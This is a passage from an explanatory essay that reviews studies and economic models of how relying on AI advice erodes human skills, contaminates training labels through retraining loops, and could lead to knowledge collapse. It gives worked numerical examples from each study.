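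The evidence comes from 25 interviews with 16 people, which began the year after the firm dropped the program. Nobody had tested the accountants' skills, before or after, and people may misremember how well they once understood something. Some of the difficulty must have come from the new system, since even an expert works more slowly in Excel than with a program built for the job. Still, several people independently described the same gaps, which were unflattering to admit. The accountants relearned the work by doing it, so the loss was not permanent. One of them said that checking the figures by hand was painstaking but made the whole process clearer.

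### Ten minutes with an assistant

Random assignment would remove most doubts about caseloads and memory, but experimenters can't easily keep people using an AI for seven years. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments, with 1,222 participants in total, in which they gave people an AI for part of a session of about 15 minutes and then took it away.

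In the first, 354 people in the United States worked through 15 fraction problems. Some could consult GPT-5 in a sidebar on the first 12. The researchers had already given it each problem and its solution, so typing "answer?" was enough to get the answer. For the last three problems, the sidebar disappeared without warning. Those who had been able to use the AI solved 57% of these problems and skipped 20%, while people who had worked unaided throughout solved 74% and skipped 11%.

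That comparison is unfair, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but anyone with the AI could meet that cutoff by copying its answers. The exclusions removed 26% of the unaided group but only 3% of the AI group, so more of the weakest participants stayed in the AI group.

The second experiment, with 667 people, avoided this by testing everyone on three easy problems before the AI appeared. The unaided group also got a sidebar of solutions they had already seen, so both groups had something taken away before the final problems. The difference between the groups shrank from 17 points to 6, as the table shows.

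| Second experiment | People | Solved, final problems (%) | Skipped, final problems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 277 | 77 | 7 |
| AI available (all) | 308 | 71 | 10 |
| – mainly asked for answers | 189 | 65 | 13 |
| – asked for hints or clarification | 82 | 76 | 5 |
| – did not use it | 37 | 89 | 7 |

The difference in problems solved is statistically significant (p = 0.019), but the difference in problems skipped is not (p = 0.24). In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, participants also performed worse on their own after AI assistance.

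People chose how to use the AI, so the last three rows can only suggest that asking it for answers caused the harm. Those who ignored the AI did better than those who never had it, though an AI they didn't use is unlikely to have taught them anything about fractions. They were probably more able or more conscientious to begin with, and the three easy problems at the start were too few to reveal this.

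People don't forget how to add fractions in ten minutes, so the experiment can show what they fail to gain, but not that a skill fades. Those without the AI had just practised on 11 problems, seeing the solution whenever they made a mistake, while most of the others had been getting answers from the AI. Some of the effect is also unwillingness, since participants earned the same whether or not they solved the problems and lost no money by giving up. But even if people could have solved every extra problem they skipped, skipping would explain only about half of the difference in the first two experiments. A single session cannot show whether the effect builds up over months of use or is gone by the next morning.

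A small trial at the AI company Anthropic tested more directly whether skills fail to form when people use AI. According to Scientific American, 52 software engineers completed a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant, and then took a quiz on what they had learned. Those who had used the assistant scored 50% on average, against 67% for the others. The assistant users did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code. The quiz came straight after the task, so the trial didn't measure the effects of long use either, but people can't retain what they haven't learned.

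### Learning from a worse expert

In these studies people learn less because they practise less. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) uses an economic model to show that novices can also end up less skilled even when they practise as much as before, because automation changes whom they work for.

Everyone in the model works for two periods, first as a novice and then as an expert. Novices do routine tasks for an expert and pick up that expert's tacit knowledge, the practical skill that nobody can fully write down. When they become experts, they have exactly the same skill as the expert they worked for. An expert needs several novices to produce anything, so only the best experts find enough of them.

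Suppose there are 12 experts and 12 novices, and each working expert needs three novices. The four best experts then train all 12 novices. If a machine takes over a third of the routine work, each expert needs only two novices, and the six best experts find work. All 12 novices still have jobs, but four of them now learn from the fifth- and sixth-best experts and will pass on that lower level of skill when they train novices themselves.

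If each expert employs *n* novices, output in Ide's model eventually grows by this factor in each generation:

growth factor = *n*^*θ*

Here *θ* is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when the best experts are further ahead of the rest. In Ide's numerical illustration, *θ* is 0.5, machines are twice as productive as novices, and further automation lowers *n* from 1.7 to 1.2. Output immediately rises by 68%, because machines do the routine work better and more experts can produce. But growth drops from about 30% per generation to about 10%. After three generations, output is back to what it would have been without the extra automation, and after four it is 16% lower. These values are not estimates for any real economy.

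A novice would gain from paying a top expert to keep her on, because she would earn more later. But she has no savings, and no bank will lend against knowledge it cannot verify or repossess. She can offer only her labour, which the machine has made less valuable. The top experts therefore automate without taking full account of what novices would have learned, and if future income matters enough, society can end up worse off.

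Ide also describes cases in which automation would not do this harm. If it saves the best experts enough time, they may take on more projects and therefore more novices in total. Automating tasks from which novices learn nothing causes no loss of knowledge, and technology that creates new work for novices speeds up the spread of skill. Unlike the example with 12 experts, the long-run growth rates also assume that exceptional experts are common enough for the best practice to keep improving indefinitely.

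#### Are trainees losing their places?

Some evidence supports the model's starting point. Hosseini and Lichtinger, whom Ide cites, found that firms adopting generative AI reduced junior employment by 9% relative to other firms, while senior employment did not change. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a 16% relative decline in early-career employment in the occupations most exposed to AI. Other findings are mixed. In Denmark, for example, Humlum and Vestergaard found that workers had adopted chatbots widely, with little measurable effect on earnings.

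None of this shows where the displaced juniors went or whom they now learn from, which is what the model is about. The closest evidence is Oyer's 2006 finding that economists who finish their training when academic jobs are scarce start at lower-ranked institutions, with lasting effects on their research productivity. That supports Ide's claim that a first placement matters, but it doesn't show that AI is making anyone's first placement worse.

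### Could the AI do the teaching?

In Ide's model, novices can learn only from an expert, but he acknowledges that AI might change this by giving beginners many examples and guidance on demand. A trainee whose mistakes were corrected by an AI all day could become more skilled than one taught by a busy senior colleague.

The Norwegian trial tested whether doctors would keep finding more polyps after the AI was removed, as Pedersen and colleagues had expected. The seven less experienced doctors found polyps in 31.9% of examinations before they had the AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after its removal. But the three doctors with the highest initial rates performed 71% of the examinations in the last phase, compared with 41% in the first. Once the analysis adjusted for who performed each examination, almost none of the gain remained (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34).

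The AI therefore seems to have helped these doctors without teaching them. It is harder to tell whether it also held them back, because the trial had no group of trainees who never used the AI. The doctors had about 17 months more experience in the last phase than in the first, and one might have expected them to improve even without AI. But Pedersen and colleagues cite a study in which trainees' detection levelled off after about 300 colonoscopies, so perhaps these doctors had little left to gain.

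AI designed to teach does better than software that only draws boxes around polyps, though perhaps not well enough. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students practised mathematics with GPT-4. The students later did worse without it, and a version built to guide them instead of giving answers removed only part of the harm. Eric So, a professor at MIT, recommends prompting ordinary chatbots to act as tutors, as Stackpole reports in *‘AI gravity’ is pulling you toward dependency. Here’s how to push back*. But people have to want a tutor. In the second fraction experiment, everyone with the AI could ask for hints, yet 61% said they had mainly asked for answers. Employees with deadlines have even less reason to ask for hints.

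### Are these the skills the AI lacks?

Some skills are not worth keeping. Drivers with automatic gearboxes forget how to change gear, and it does them no harm, as Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2024) point out. The accounting manager in their study still considered the automated software highly beneficial, although he thought complacency had caught his team off guard. He may be right about the benefits, since seven years of faster work and correct reports could easily be worth the effort of relearning.

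The firm also didn't lose much unique human knowledge, since by all accounts this program was almost never wrong. The accountants lost backup knowledge, which the program also contained and which they needed only when managers took the program away. The same applies to the fraction problems, for which the AI had the solutions. Backup knowledge is valuable to a hospital whose network may fail or a firm that may change suppliers. But someone in the loop to catch the AI's errors needs to be good at the cases the AI gets wrong, which a test of her unaided accuracy doesn't measure separately.

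To see how much this matters, suppose that the skills of the person in the 100-case example fade until she is right on only 60 cases unaided, instead of 70. The table shows what happens if the ten lost answers are all on cases the AI gets right, spread in proportion to her earlier right answers, or all on cases the AI gets wrong. She still follows right and wrong advice at the same rates as before.

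| Where she lost ten answers | Right unaided | Only she is right | Right when advised | Either is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (no fading) | 70 | 14 | 80.2 | 94 |
| Where the AI is right | 60 | 14 | 76.2 | 94 |
| In proportion | 60 | 12 | 75.6 | 92 |
| Where the AI is wrong | 60 | 4 | 73.2 | 84 |

If an employer tested her without the AI, she would score 60 in each of the last three rows, even though she has all of her unique knowledge in one and has lost more than two thirds of it in another. The AI alone is right on 80 cases, and in all three rows she now does worse than that even with its advice. So even a loss of skill limited to cases the AI can handle strengthens the argument for removing her.

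There are reasons to expect either extreme. If an organisation gives the AI only the cases it is good at, people lose practice on those cases but keep practising on the others, which points to the second row. But people who see the AI's answer to everything may stop using the skills they need to find its mistakes. The engineers who had used an assistant did worst at finding errors in code, and the accountants stopped checking reports. A doctor who has learned to wait for the software to mark polyps will tend to miss the ones it doesn't mark.

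Unique knowledge that consists of information is less likely to fade than skill. Someone doesn't need practice to remember that a patient broke his leg this morning, but she may need practice to see why it matters. The radiologists in the previous section made better diagnoses when they had the patient's clinical history, and they had spent years learning what to look for in one. A trainee who has always had the AI's prediction beside the history could get less from the same information, though nobody seems to have tested this.

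The colonoscopy studies don't show which row of the table applies, because they measured only how often doctors found something without the AI. A hospital could learn more by running the software during those examinations, hiding its output from the doctors, and counting the adenomas that the doctor found and the software missed. If that number held steady while the overall detection rate fell, the doctors would be losing only the ability to find adenomas that the software can also find.

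## What happens when people's answers train the AI that advises them?

In the studies of fading skill, people changed while the AI stayed the same. An organisation can also use people's decisions to change the AI. A hospital might do so in four steps:

1. It trains an AI on diagnoses that its doctors made in the past.
2. The AI advises the doctors on new patients.
3. The hospital records the diagnoses that the doctors make after seeing the advice.
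4. It trains a new version of the AI, using those records as labels (the answers from which an AI learns). The new version advises the doctors, and the hospital goes back to step 3.

The first labels contain only what the doctors knew, but later labels mix that with what the AI told them, and the records don't show which is which.

This loop is a case of performative prediction, in which a system's predictions change the data that people later use to test or retrain it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) introduced the subject and showed that repeated retraining leads to a stable point if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the AI. At a stable point, the AI already fits the data that its own use produces, so retraining no longer changes it.

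*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) reviews several such loops. A bank may charge an applicant a higher interest rate because an AI predicts that he will default, and the higher rate may then cause the default. A bank that trains its next AI only on approved loans has a different problem, because it never learns how the people it rejected would have done. In the hospital's loop, the AI's advice changes the recorded answer but not the patient's disease. The records could therefore be checked against the actual disease, but the hospital often can't afford to find out what it is.

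### Agreement without accuracy

Suppose an AI labels a photograph "wolf", and a person who isn't sure accepts the suggestion. The organisation now has two labels, but the person's only repeats the AI's, so a new AI can't learn anything from it that wasn't already in the first label. If the person had recognised the wolf herself, her label would have been independent evidence, but the record would look the same.

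The 100-case example shows how misleading such records can be. Suppose the cases are yes-or-no questions, so a person and an AI that are both wrong give the same answer. Without advice, they agree on 62 cases, the 56 that both get right and the 6 that both get wrong. With advice, they also agree on the 14.4 cases where she accepts right advice and the 4.2 where she accepts wrong advice, for a total of 80.6. If she later stops checking and accepts everything, they will agree on all 100, but her accuracy will fall from 80.2% to 80%.

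Agreement matters because it is often the only measure an organisation has. *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024) describes a healthcare company that judges its AI by how well it matches doctors' diagnoses, because establishing the true diagnosis would cost too much. If a company judged the AI in the example this way, the AI's score would rise from 62% to 100% without any change to the AI.

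An individual advised label is still more likely to be right than an unadvised one. But advised labels do harm when an AI learns the most common answer from many of them, for the same reason that shared advice harms a large crowd of voters. On the cases the old AI got wrong, most unadvised labels are right, but just under half of the advised ones are. The new AI would therefore correct the old one's mistakes if it learned from enough unadvised labels, but repeat them if it learned from enough advised ones.

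### Upward and downward spirals

Sühr and colleagues' theory describes what happens over many rounds of retraining. It is based on what they call the collaborative characteristic function, which gives the quality of people's answers when they are advised by an AI of a given quality. They assume that each new AI becomes exactly as good as the advised answers it trains on.

The next AI learns from people's answers, so it starts from a higher level if they improved on the previous AI's answers and from a lower level if they made them worse. A stable point is a level at which people advised by the AI answer exactly as well as the AI does, so quality stays the same in every later round.

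Sühr and colleagues prove that if people never make the AI's answers worse, whatever the AI's level of quality, then quality never falls and eventually reaches a stable point. If people never make the answers better, quality never rises and also reaches a stable point. When people improve the answers at some levels of quality and worsen them at others, there may be several stable points, and the quality of the first AI determines which one the loop reaches. The company can't tell a good stable point from a bad one, because its AI matches its staff at both.

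The person in the 100-case example has such a function. With her numbers, the earlier formula for advised accuracy simplifies to 0.49 + 0.39*a*, where *a* is the AI's accuracy. The table shows what happens if the organisation retrains the AI on her answers and her habits never change.

| AI's accuracy at the start (%) | After 1 round | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 68.5 | 75.7 | 78.5 | 79.6 |
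| 80 | 80.2 | 80.3 | 80.3 | 80.3 |
| 95 | 86.1 | 82.6 | 81.2 | 80.7 |

All three AIs approach 80.3%. Her answers greatly improve the poor AI but make the excellent one much worse, because she rejects 40% of its correct advice and the next version learns from those rejections.

The stable point follows from the threshold at which an AI working alone does as well as an advised person:

AI's odds at the stable point = person's odds × (1 − *w*)/(1 − *u*)

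As before, *u* is her uptake of right advice and *w* is her uptake of wrong advice. If she can't tell good advice from bad, *u* equals *w* and the AI ends up exactly as accurate as she is unaided. The better she tells them apart, the more the AI's accuracy can exceed her unaided accuracy.

This calculation assumes that her errors stay independent of the AI's, but retraining makes that less likely. A new AI that learns from her answers will also learn some of her mistakes. As the two increasingly fail on the same cases, they disagree less often, and each has fewer chances to correct the other. The loop may then settle well before it reaches 80.3%, at a level that depends on where it began.

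The seven studies of doctors from an earlier section show that training on doctors' answers could make an AI better or worse. In the three where advised doctors beat the AI alone, their diagnoses could have improved the next version. In the other four, retraining on the doctors' diagnoses would have made the AI worse, under Sühr and colleagues' assumption about learning. Its accuracy on heart traces, for example, would have dropped from 70% to 66% in one round.

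### An experiment with knapsacks

To estimate the function for a real task, Sühr and colleagues needed a task with a known best answer that people can't easily find. They chose the knapsack problem, in which participants saw 18 items, each with a weight and a value, and tried to pack the most valuable selection within a weight limit. A computer can find the best selection, so the researchers could score every answer as a percentage of the highest possible value. Adding items at random until the knapsack is full scores about 60%.

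They recruited 1,408 people in the United Kingdom through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and analysed the results of 1,289, excluding those who had reloaded the page or used the browser's back button. Each person had three minutes for each of ten problems. Some worked alone, and others saw recommendations from one of six AIs, whose average scores ranged from 72% to 92%.

People without an AI scored 90.9%. Those who saw the weakest AI's recommendations scored 89.4%, far better than the AI but 1.5 points below the unaided group, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.147). Those who saw the best AI's recommendations scored 92.6%, about half a point above the AI, which could also be chance (p = 0.46). The researchers therefore place a stable point at about 92%. A company that started with the weakest AI would get most of the way there in one round, because its next AI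 would learn from answers that score 89.4%.

Participants could have done even better by always submitting the higher-valued of two selections, their own and the AI's, since the screen showed both values. They followed better AIs more often, but when they departed from a better AI, they were more likely to submit something worse than its recommendation. If everyone had always submitted the higher-valued selection, the stable point would have been above 92%. Few workplaces could use that rule. A doctor's screen, for example, can't show how good each diagnosis is.

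Paying people more made no clear difference to their scores. Everyone who averaged at least 70% earned £2. The researchers also gave separate groups a bonus of 0, 2, 10 or 20 pence for each percentage point above 70, so at the highest rate a score of 90% earned another £4. Average scores ranged from 88.6% to 90%, and the group with the largest bonus had the lowest average. A quiz to check that people understood the bonus didn't change the result.

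But the researchers varied the bonus only for people who worked without an AI, so they can't say whether money affects how people treat advice. In the film experiments described earlier, money made people resist wrong suggestions more often. Paying people could therefore still improve the labels they produce with advice, even if it doesn't improve the ones they produce alone.

Sühr and colleagues also did not run the loop. To save money, they trained all six AIs on the best solutions and measured what people did with each one. In a real loop, every AI after the first would learn from people's answers and copy some of their blind spots. The AIs in the experiment probably made different mistakes from the ones people make, and people can notice and correct such mistakes more easily. The result is therefore better evidence that people can improve a poor AI's answers than that repeated retraining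 would raise performance to 92%.

The experiment also included no AI that scored above 92%, the range where retraining on people's answers looks most dangerous. Between the weakest and the best AI, each extra point in the AI's score raised people's scores by only about 0.16 points. If that trend continued, people advised by an AI that scored 99% would score about 94%, and retraining the AI on their answers would lower its score by about five points. But the trend might not continue, because people might well defer more to an AI that was almost never wrong.

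### How much independent judgement is enough?

People needn't ignore the AI for their labels to be useful. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) proves that under certain conditions even a little information that doesn't depend on the AI eventually determines what the AI learns. His basic model divides the average recorded outcome into two parts:

average outcome = *α* × stable signal + *β* × AI's current prediction

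The stable signal is whatever influences the outcome independently of the AI. In Hardt's example, the outcome is how long visitors watch a video, and the signal might be the video's quality. The prediction also affects how long they watch, because the platform displays a video more prominently if it expects people to watch it.

The same equation can describe the labels used to train an AI. Suppose valuers would put a house at £150,000 on their own, but the AI predicts £50,000. They give their own judgement a weight of 10% and the AI's prediction 90%, so they record £60,000. The company retrains the AI on that figure, and it now predicts £60,000. The valuers next record £69,000, then about £77,000. The gap between the AI's prediction and the valuers' own judgement shrinks by a tenth each round, so it takes 22 rounds to remove 90% of the original error.

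Hardt assumes that *α* is above zero because, at zero, the valuers would copy the AI and its prediction would never change. They would record £50,000, and the retrained AI would predict £50,000 again.

Influence can also be so strong that predictions grow without limit. This can happen if *β* is 1 or more, for example because promoting a video adds more viewing time than the platform predicted. Hardt shows that penalizing large predictions during training can prevent this, however large *β* is. The AI then settles on predictions proportional to the stable signal. It would rank the videos correctly by quality but might predict the wrong number of minutes for all of them.

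A company could skip most of the rounds by calculating where the valuation will settle. The AI's valuation rose by £10,000 in the first round and £9,000 in the second. Dividing the second rise by the first gives *β*, or 0.9, which the company can use to calculate that the valuation will settle at £150,000. Hardt proves that three successive versions of an AI are enough for this calculation in his basic model. The method works only if the AI's influence stays the same from round to round, and his proof ignores the random variation that a company with limited data would face.

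Hardt thinks his result explains why retraining doesn't necessarily ruin an AI. Some researchers have found that language models deteriorate when they train repeatedly on text that language models wrote, a problem they call model collapse. Others have found that adding fresh human text, or keeping the old human text, can prevent it. Hardt's analysis supports the second finding, because human text supplies a signal that doesn't come from the AI.

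The theory is only partly reassuring about labels, because the independent human judgement that survives may be wrong. If all the valuers undervalue houses near railways, the AI will end up doing the same.

That judgement may also weaken as people use the AI. Suppose the weight the valuers give to their own view halves every round, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on. The AI's valuation then rises from £50,000 to £60,000, £64,500 and about £66,600, but never passes £69,000. About four fifths of the original error remains permanently, even though the valuers always give their own view some weight. Hardt's proof allows the signal and the AI's influence to change over time, but it requires the influence to stay below a fixed limit. That condition would fail if people came to rely on the AI completely.

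### Advice the organisation doesn't know about

An organisation could try to avoid this loop by buying labels from people who have never seen its AI, but that works only if they don't consult another AI. Someone who earns a few cents per label has an obvious reason to paste the question into a chatbot, and the answer looks like any other to the buyer.

In the film experiments, when no money was at stake, online workers with access to a language model lost about two thirds of their correct answers. A company that trained a new AI on their answers would have taught it mainly the language model's errors, while believing they came from people. The model was almost always wrong in those experiments, so the results show how much contamination is possible when an AI fails, not how common it is in ordinary labelling.

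Using a different company's AI wouldn't necessarily help. In the forecasting comparison described earlier, language models from three companies made strongly correlated errors. An annotator who secretly used one company's model could therefore supply labels that repeat the mistakes of another company's model.

A buyer can test for copying by including some questions that common AIs get wrong and whose answers it knows. On questions that AIs get right, a copied answer looks the same as a correct independent one. Suppose careful people working without AI get 70% of the test questions right, and a batch of annotators gets 49%. If copied answers are always wrong on these questions, about 30% of the annotators' answers came from an AI, because the other 70%, answered with 70% accuracy, would produce a score of 49%. Carelessness would also lower the score, so the buyer should check whether the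 wrong answers match the ones AIs give.

### An AI that summarises what everyone believes

Language models learn from what people write, and people increasingly write after consulting a language model. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models this loop mathematically, with an AI that combines a population's beliefs and reports the result back to that population.

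Acemoglu and colleagues begin with a standard model of social learning by the statistician Morris DeGroot. Everyone starts with one private estimate of some quantity, such as the risk of a disease. The estimates contain independent errors but are right on average. In each period, people replace their belief with a weighted average of the beliefs of those they listen to, until everyone believes the same thing. Ideally, this shared belief would be the simple average of all the original estimates. The "learning gap" is their term for the distance between the shared belief and that average.

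The AI adds a step to each period. It takes a weighted average of everyone's current beliefs and mixes it with its own previous output, and people then mix the result into their beliefs. The weights determine how strongly each group's beliefs count in the AI's training. The AI keeps a share *ρ* of its previous output, so an AI with a low *ρ* updates quickly.

Suppose a majority makes up two thirds of a population, and two people from the same group are five times as likely to listen to each other as two people from different groups. In proportion to its size, the majority should have 67% of the influence on the final belief through its original estimates. Without an AI, it has 76%, because its members mostly hear one another and the minority also hears a good deal from the majority.

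The next table adds an AI whose training weights each group by its share of the population. The percentages are the majority's influence on the final belief, calculated with Acemoglu and colleagues' formula. In each period, the fast AI keeps 10% of its previous output and the slow one keeps 90%.

| How much people rely on the AI | Fast AI (%) | Slow AI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups: 20% | 72 | 69 |
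| Majority: 5%; minority: 90% | 80 | 72 |

In three of the four cases, the AI brings the majority's influence closer to the ideal of 67%. But if the minority relies heavily on a fast AI that the majority almost ignores, the majority's influence rises to 80%, further from the ideal than without any AI. Members of the majority keep repeating their own beliefs, and the AI passes them on to the minority, whose members give up what they knew.

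In Acemoglu and colleagues' main theorem, an AI's designers don't know exactly how segregated a population is or how much each group relies on the AI. They want training weights that reduce the learning gap across a range of segregation levels and every pattern of reliance. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that some range of weights does this if the AI updates more slowly than a threshold speed, but essentially no weights do if it updates faster.

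Changing the weights to favour one group is also risky. If both groups rely on the AI equally and its training gives the majority in the example more than 80% of the weight, the AI always makes learning worse, and the harm grows with segregation. Giving the minority more than half the weight can correct the majority's excess influence, but when people rely on the AI only a little, this improves learning only if segregation is moderate. When segregation is low, the extra weight overcorrects, and when it is high, the two groups hear too little from each other to limit the AI's bias.

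The theorem's test is demanding because an AI fails if it increases the learning gap in just one combination of circumstances, even an extreme one in which one group ignores the AI and the other relies on it almost completely. An AI that fails could still improve what most real populations believe. Acemoglu and colleagues don't estimate the threshold for any real system, so a developer can't use their result to judge whether retraining every month is too often.

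Slow updating also has an advantage in this model that it might lack in practice. People receive their private estimates at the start and never learn anything new. The AI's first output summarises those estimates before people have influenced one another, and a slow AI preserves more of that summary. If the risk of the disease changed every year, a slow AI would also preserve outdated information. The model also leaves out knowledge collapse, in which people stop producing the knowledge that an AI would summarise, because no one in the model chooses how much to find out.

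#### One AI for everything, or several?

Acemoglu and colleagues also compare a single global AI with local ones. They now suppose there are two topics and each group has first-hand information about only one. One group might know about local health services and the other about local jobs. Each local AI learns about one topic from the group that knows about it, and that group relies on that AI more than the other group does.

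They prove that these local AIs improve learning on both topics, however quickly they update. If a single global AI replaces them, learning worsens on at least one topic. The global AI uses the same training weights for both, so giving the first group more weight improves learning about health but worsens it about jobs, and giving it less does the reverse.

The results depend heavily on the researchers' assumptions. In their calculations, the truth is one and people who know nothing about a topic start with a belief of zero, so an AI that learns from them pulls the answer in the wrong direction. The researchers also assume that someone has already decided which group each local AI should learn from. In practice, that decision can be the hardest part, because people who know little about a subject may write about it at length.

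The result also depends more on the shared weights than on the number of AIs. A single system that gave more weight to nurses on health and to employers on jobs would avoid the conflict, at least in its training. The comparison supports keeping track of who had first-hand knowledge of what, which a company could do with one AI or several.

### Who repairs an ageing AI?

Even an AI that never learns from answers people gave with its advice eventually needs people's knowledge, because the world changes after the AI is trained. A network that inspects products in a factory may start missing defects when the factory changes its materials. In "Fading Memories", a paper in the *Academy of Management Review*, Jin Gerlach and Don Lange argue that using such a system can remove the expertise needed to fix it. The University of Passau's *The AI knowledge trap* summarises the paper.

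Gerlach and Lange describe a cycle of use and repair. While the AI does a task, employees practise it less, forget it or leave, and new employees learn less of it. The AI meanwhile becomes outdated. To repair it, the firm needs new training data, someone to check whether the model's variables are still relevant, and experts who can judge which predictions are wrong. By then, the firm may have too few people who can do this work. A poor repair leaves it with a worse AI. The firm uses that AI until the next repair, when it has even fewer experts.

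Gerlach and Lange based this theory on existing research on organisations and computer science. They collected no new data, so they haven't shown how often firms get caught in the cycle or how quickly it runs.

The accounting firm in the previous section fits part of this cycle. Its accountants had stopped keeping up with changes to tax law, which anyone updating the firm's program would need to know about. But the firm replaced the program instead of repairing it, and the accountants' recovery suggests that a firm can sometimes escape the cycle.

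The severity of the problem depends on where a firm can get correct answers. A lender eventually finds out which borrowers defaulted, and a hospital can send a growth to a laboratory. Both can therefore detect an AI's mistakes without relying entirely on their own staff's opinion, though the lender doesn't learn whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. A firm may also get correct answers by hiring outside experts, unless its competitors have been using similar AIs for just as long. The theory applies best to work where expert judgement is the only standard, such as deciding whether an online post is abusive or whether an essay deserves a pass.

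In that kind of work, the firm may not notice that its AI needs repair. Gerlach and Lange warn that employees who uncritically adopt an outdated AI's decisions can corrupt their own knowledge. Suppose a slang word takes on a harmful meaning, but an AI still treats it as harmless. Moderators who learned the job from that AI may make the same mistake. If the firm asks them to check a sample of the AI's decisions, they will approve most of its mistakes, and the firm will conclude that the AI still works.

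## Could good AI advice run down the knowledge a society shares?

Good AI advice can give people less reason to find things out for themselves, and others then lose the benefit of what they would have discovered. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model how people decide how much to find out, and prove that very accurate advice can lead to knowledge collapse, a long-run state in which people stop producing the shared knowledge that good decisions depend on. The result is purely theoretical, and the working paper has not been peer reviewed.

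### Learning for oneself and for others

Acemoglu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge is useful to a whole community, for example how a disease works and which drugs treat it. Context-specific knowledge is about one case, such as a particular patient's symptoms. The two are complements, so each is worth more to someone who has the other. In their model, context-specific knowledge is even worthless on its own, like a doctor's notes on every symptom of a disease she doesn't understand.

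The same effort produces both kinds of knowledge. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug gets the full benefit of repairing her own system. She also learns something general about the software, but nearly all the benefit of that lesson goes to other users. In the model, each person's contribution to shared knowledge is too small to affect her own results, so she considers only her own case when she decides how hard to work.

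AI advice concerns a person's own case, so the better it is, the less she gains by investigating that case herself. A larger stock of general knowledge makes her own findings more useful, so she gains more by investigating.

### The equations

Everyone makes two guesses, one about a general fact and one about her own case, and each must be close enough to the truth. A guess of precision *p* (one divided by the variance of its error) is close enough with probability *G*(*p*), which is 68% at a precision of 1, 84% at 2 and 95% at 4. In the simplest version, a person succeeds only if both guesses are good:

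payoff = *G*(*X*) × *G*(*s* + *λe* + *A*) − *e*^*α*/*α*

*X* is the shared stock of general knowledge, measured as the precision it gives to everyone's general guess. For her own case, *s* is what she knows without trying, *λe* is what her effort *e* adds, and *A* is the precision of the AI's advice. The last term is the cost of effort. Since *G* rises more and more slowly, a higher *A* reduces the gain from extra effort.

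The shared stock changes from one generation to the next according to this law of motion:

next *X* = 1 / (*D* + 1/(*X* + *Ke*))

*K* combines how much general knowledge a unit of effort yields with how many people pool what they learn. *D* measures how much the world changes between generations, such as through new diseases or financial products. The stock *X* can shrink only because of this change, which also prevents it from ever exceeding 1/*D*. If nobody makes an effort, *X* falls towards zero. The AI's precision does not appear in this equation, so advice harms the shared stock only by reducing *e*.

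### A numerical illustration

The numbers below illustrate how the equations behave and are not estimates for any real community. Let *s* = 1, *λ* = 10, *D* = 0.25, *K* = 1,000 and *α* = 1.2. Without an AI, people eventually get the general part right 95% of the time and both parts right 84% of the time. Their payoff, net of effort, is 76 on a scale where 100 is certain success without effort.

An AI with a precision of 3 then becomes available. The first generation to use it makes over 99% less effort, and its payoff rises to 91, because it combines excellent advice with general knowledge inherited from its predecessors. But it adds little to that knowledge. The next three generations have payoffs of 82, 77 and then 73, which is lower than before the AI existed. Each person still did as well as she could with the knowledge she inherited, and refusing the advice would have left her worse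 off.

The table shows where the same community ends up with AIs of different precision. The last column gives the tipping point, the starting level of general knowledge below which that knowledge collapses.

| AI's precision | Own case right with no effort (%) | General part right, long run (%) | Long-run payoff | Collapse if general part starts below (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 68.3 | 95 | 76 | under 1 |
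| 1 | 84.3 | 95 | 82 | under 1 |
| 2 | 91.7 | 93 | 85 | 2 |
| 2.5 | 93.9 | 87 | 82 | 9 |
| 2.8 | 94.9 | 74 | 70 | 25 |
| 3 | 95.4 | 0 | 0 | any level |

Welfare peaks at a precision of about 2. Up to that point, people gain more from better advice and less work than they lose from the decline in general knowledge. Beyond it, advice about their own case is already so good that improving it adds little, while general knowledge is becoming scarce and each further loss does more harm. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that welfare has a single peak under a mild condition on how much people already know about their own case.

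The collapse is abrupt. The community can still get the general part right half the time when the precision of the AI's advice is just below about 2.9, but no general knowledge can last once precision rises just above that point, even though users would barely notice the improvement in the advice.

Below that threshold, the community's stock of knowledge has two stable steady states, which are levels it returns to after a small disturbance. One is the high level in the third column and the other is zero. The stock moves to the high level if it starts above the tipping point and falls to zero if it starts below. As the AI improves, the tipping point rises, so a smaller setback is enough to start a collapse.

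### How sharply people cut back

Such a trap can exist only if effort responds strongly enough to its reward. The elasticity of effort, 1/(*α* − 1), is the percentage by which effort falls when its reward falls by 1%. Zero knowledge is a stable outcome only if this elasticity exceeds 4, and in the illustration it is 5.

The number 4 comes from the case where very little general knowledge is left. If the stock falls to a quarter of its size, maintaining it takes only a sixteenth of the effort, but the reward for effort halves. This is because a guess's chance of success is proportional to the square root of its precision when precision is low. With an elasticity of 4, people cut their effort to exactly a sixteenth. With an elasticity of 5, they cut it to about a thirty-second, which is too little, so the stock keeps shrinking. With an elasticity of 1, they only halve it, and the stock recovers.

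If *α* is 2 instead of 1.2, the elasticity is 1 and the loss of shared knowledge in the illustration is much smaller. An AI with a precision of 3 cuts effort by 57%, but people still get the general part right 95% of the time. With an AI precise enough to get their own case right 99.9% of the time, they still get the general part right 89% of the time. Advice still erodes shared knowledge, but never to zero at any finite precision.

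Kallel and El Louadi (2026) point out in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* that nobody has measured this elasticity. They suggest comparing workplaces that introduce AI at different times and counting what employees contribute to shared records. But they acknowledge that this would measure how public contributions respond to AI rather than how effort responds to its reward. It would also capture only the short-run response, whereas collapse depends on what people do over decades.

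### Pooling, machine discoveries and choosing what to learn

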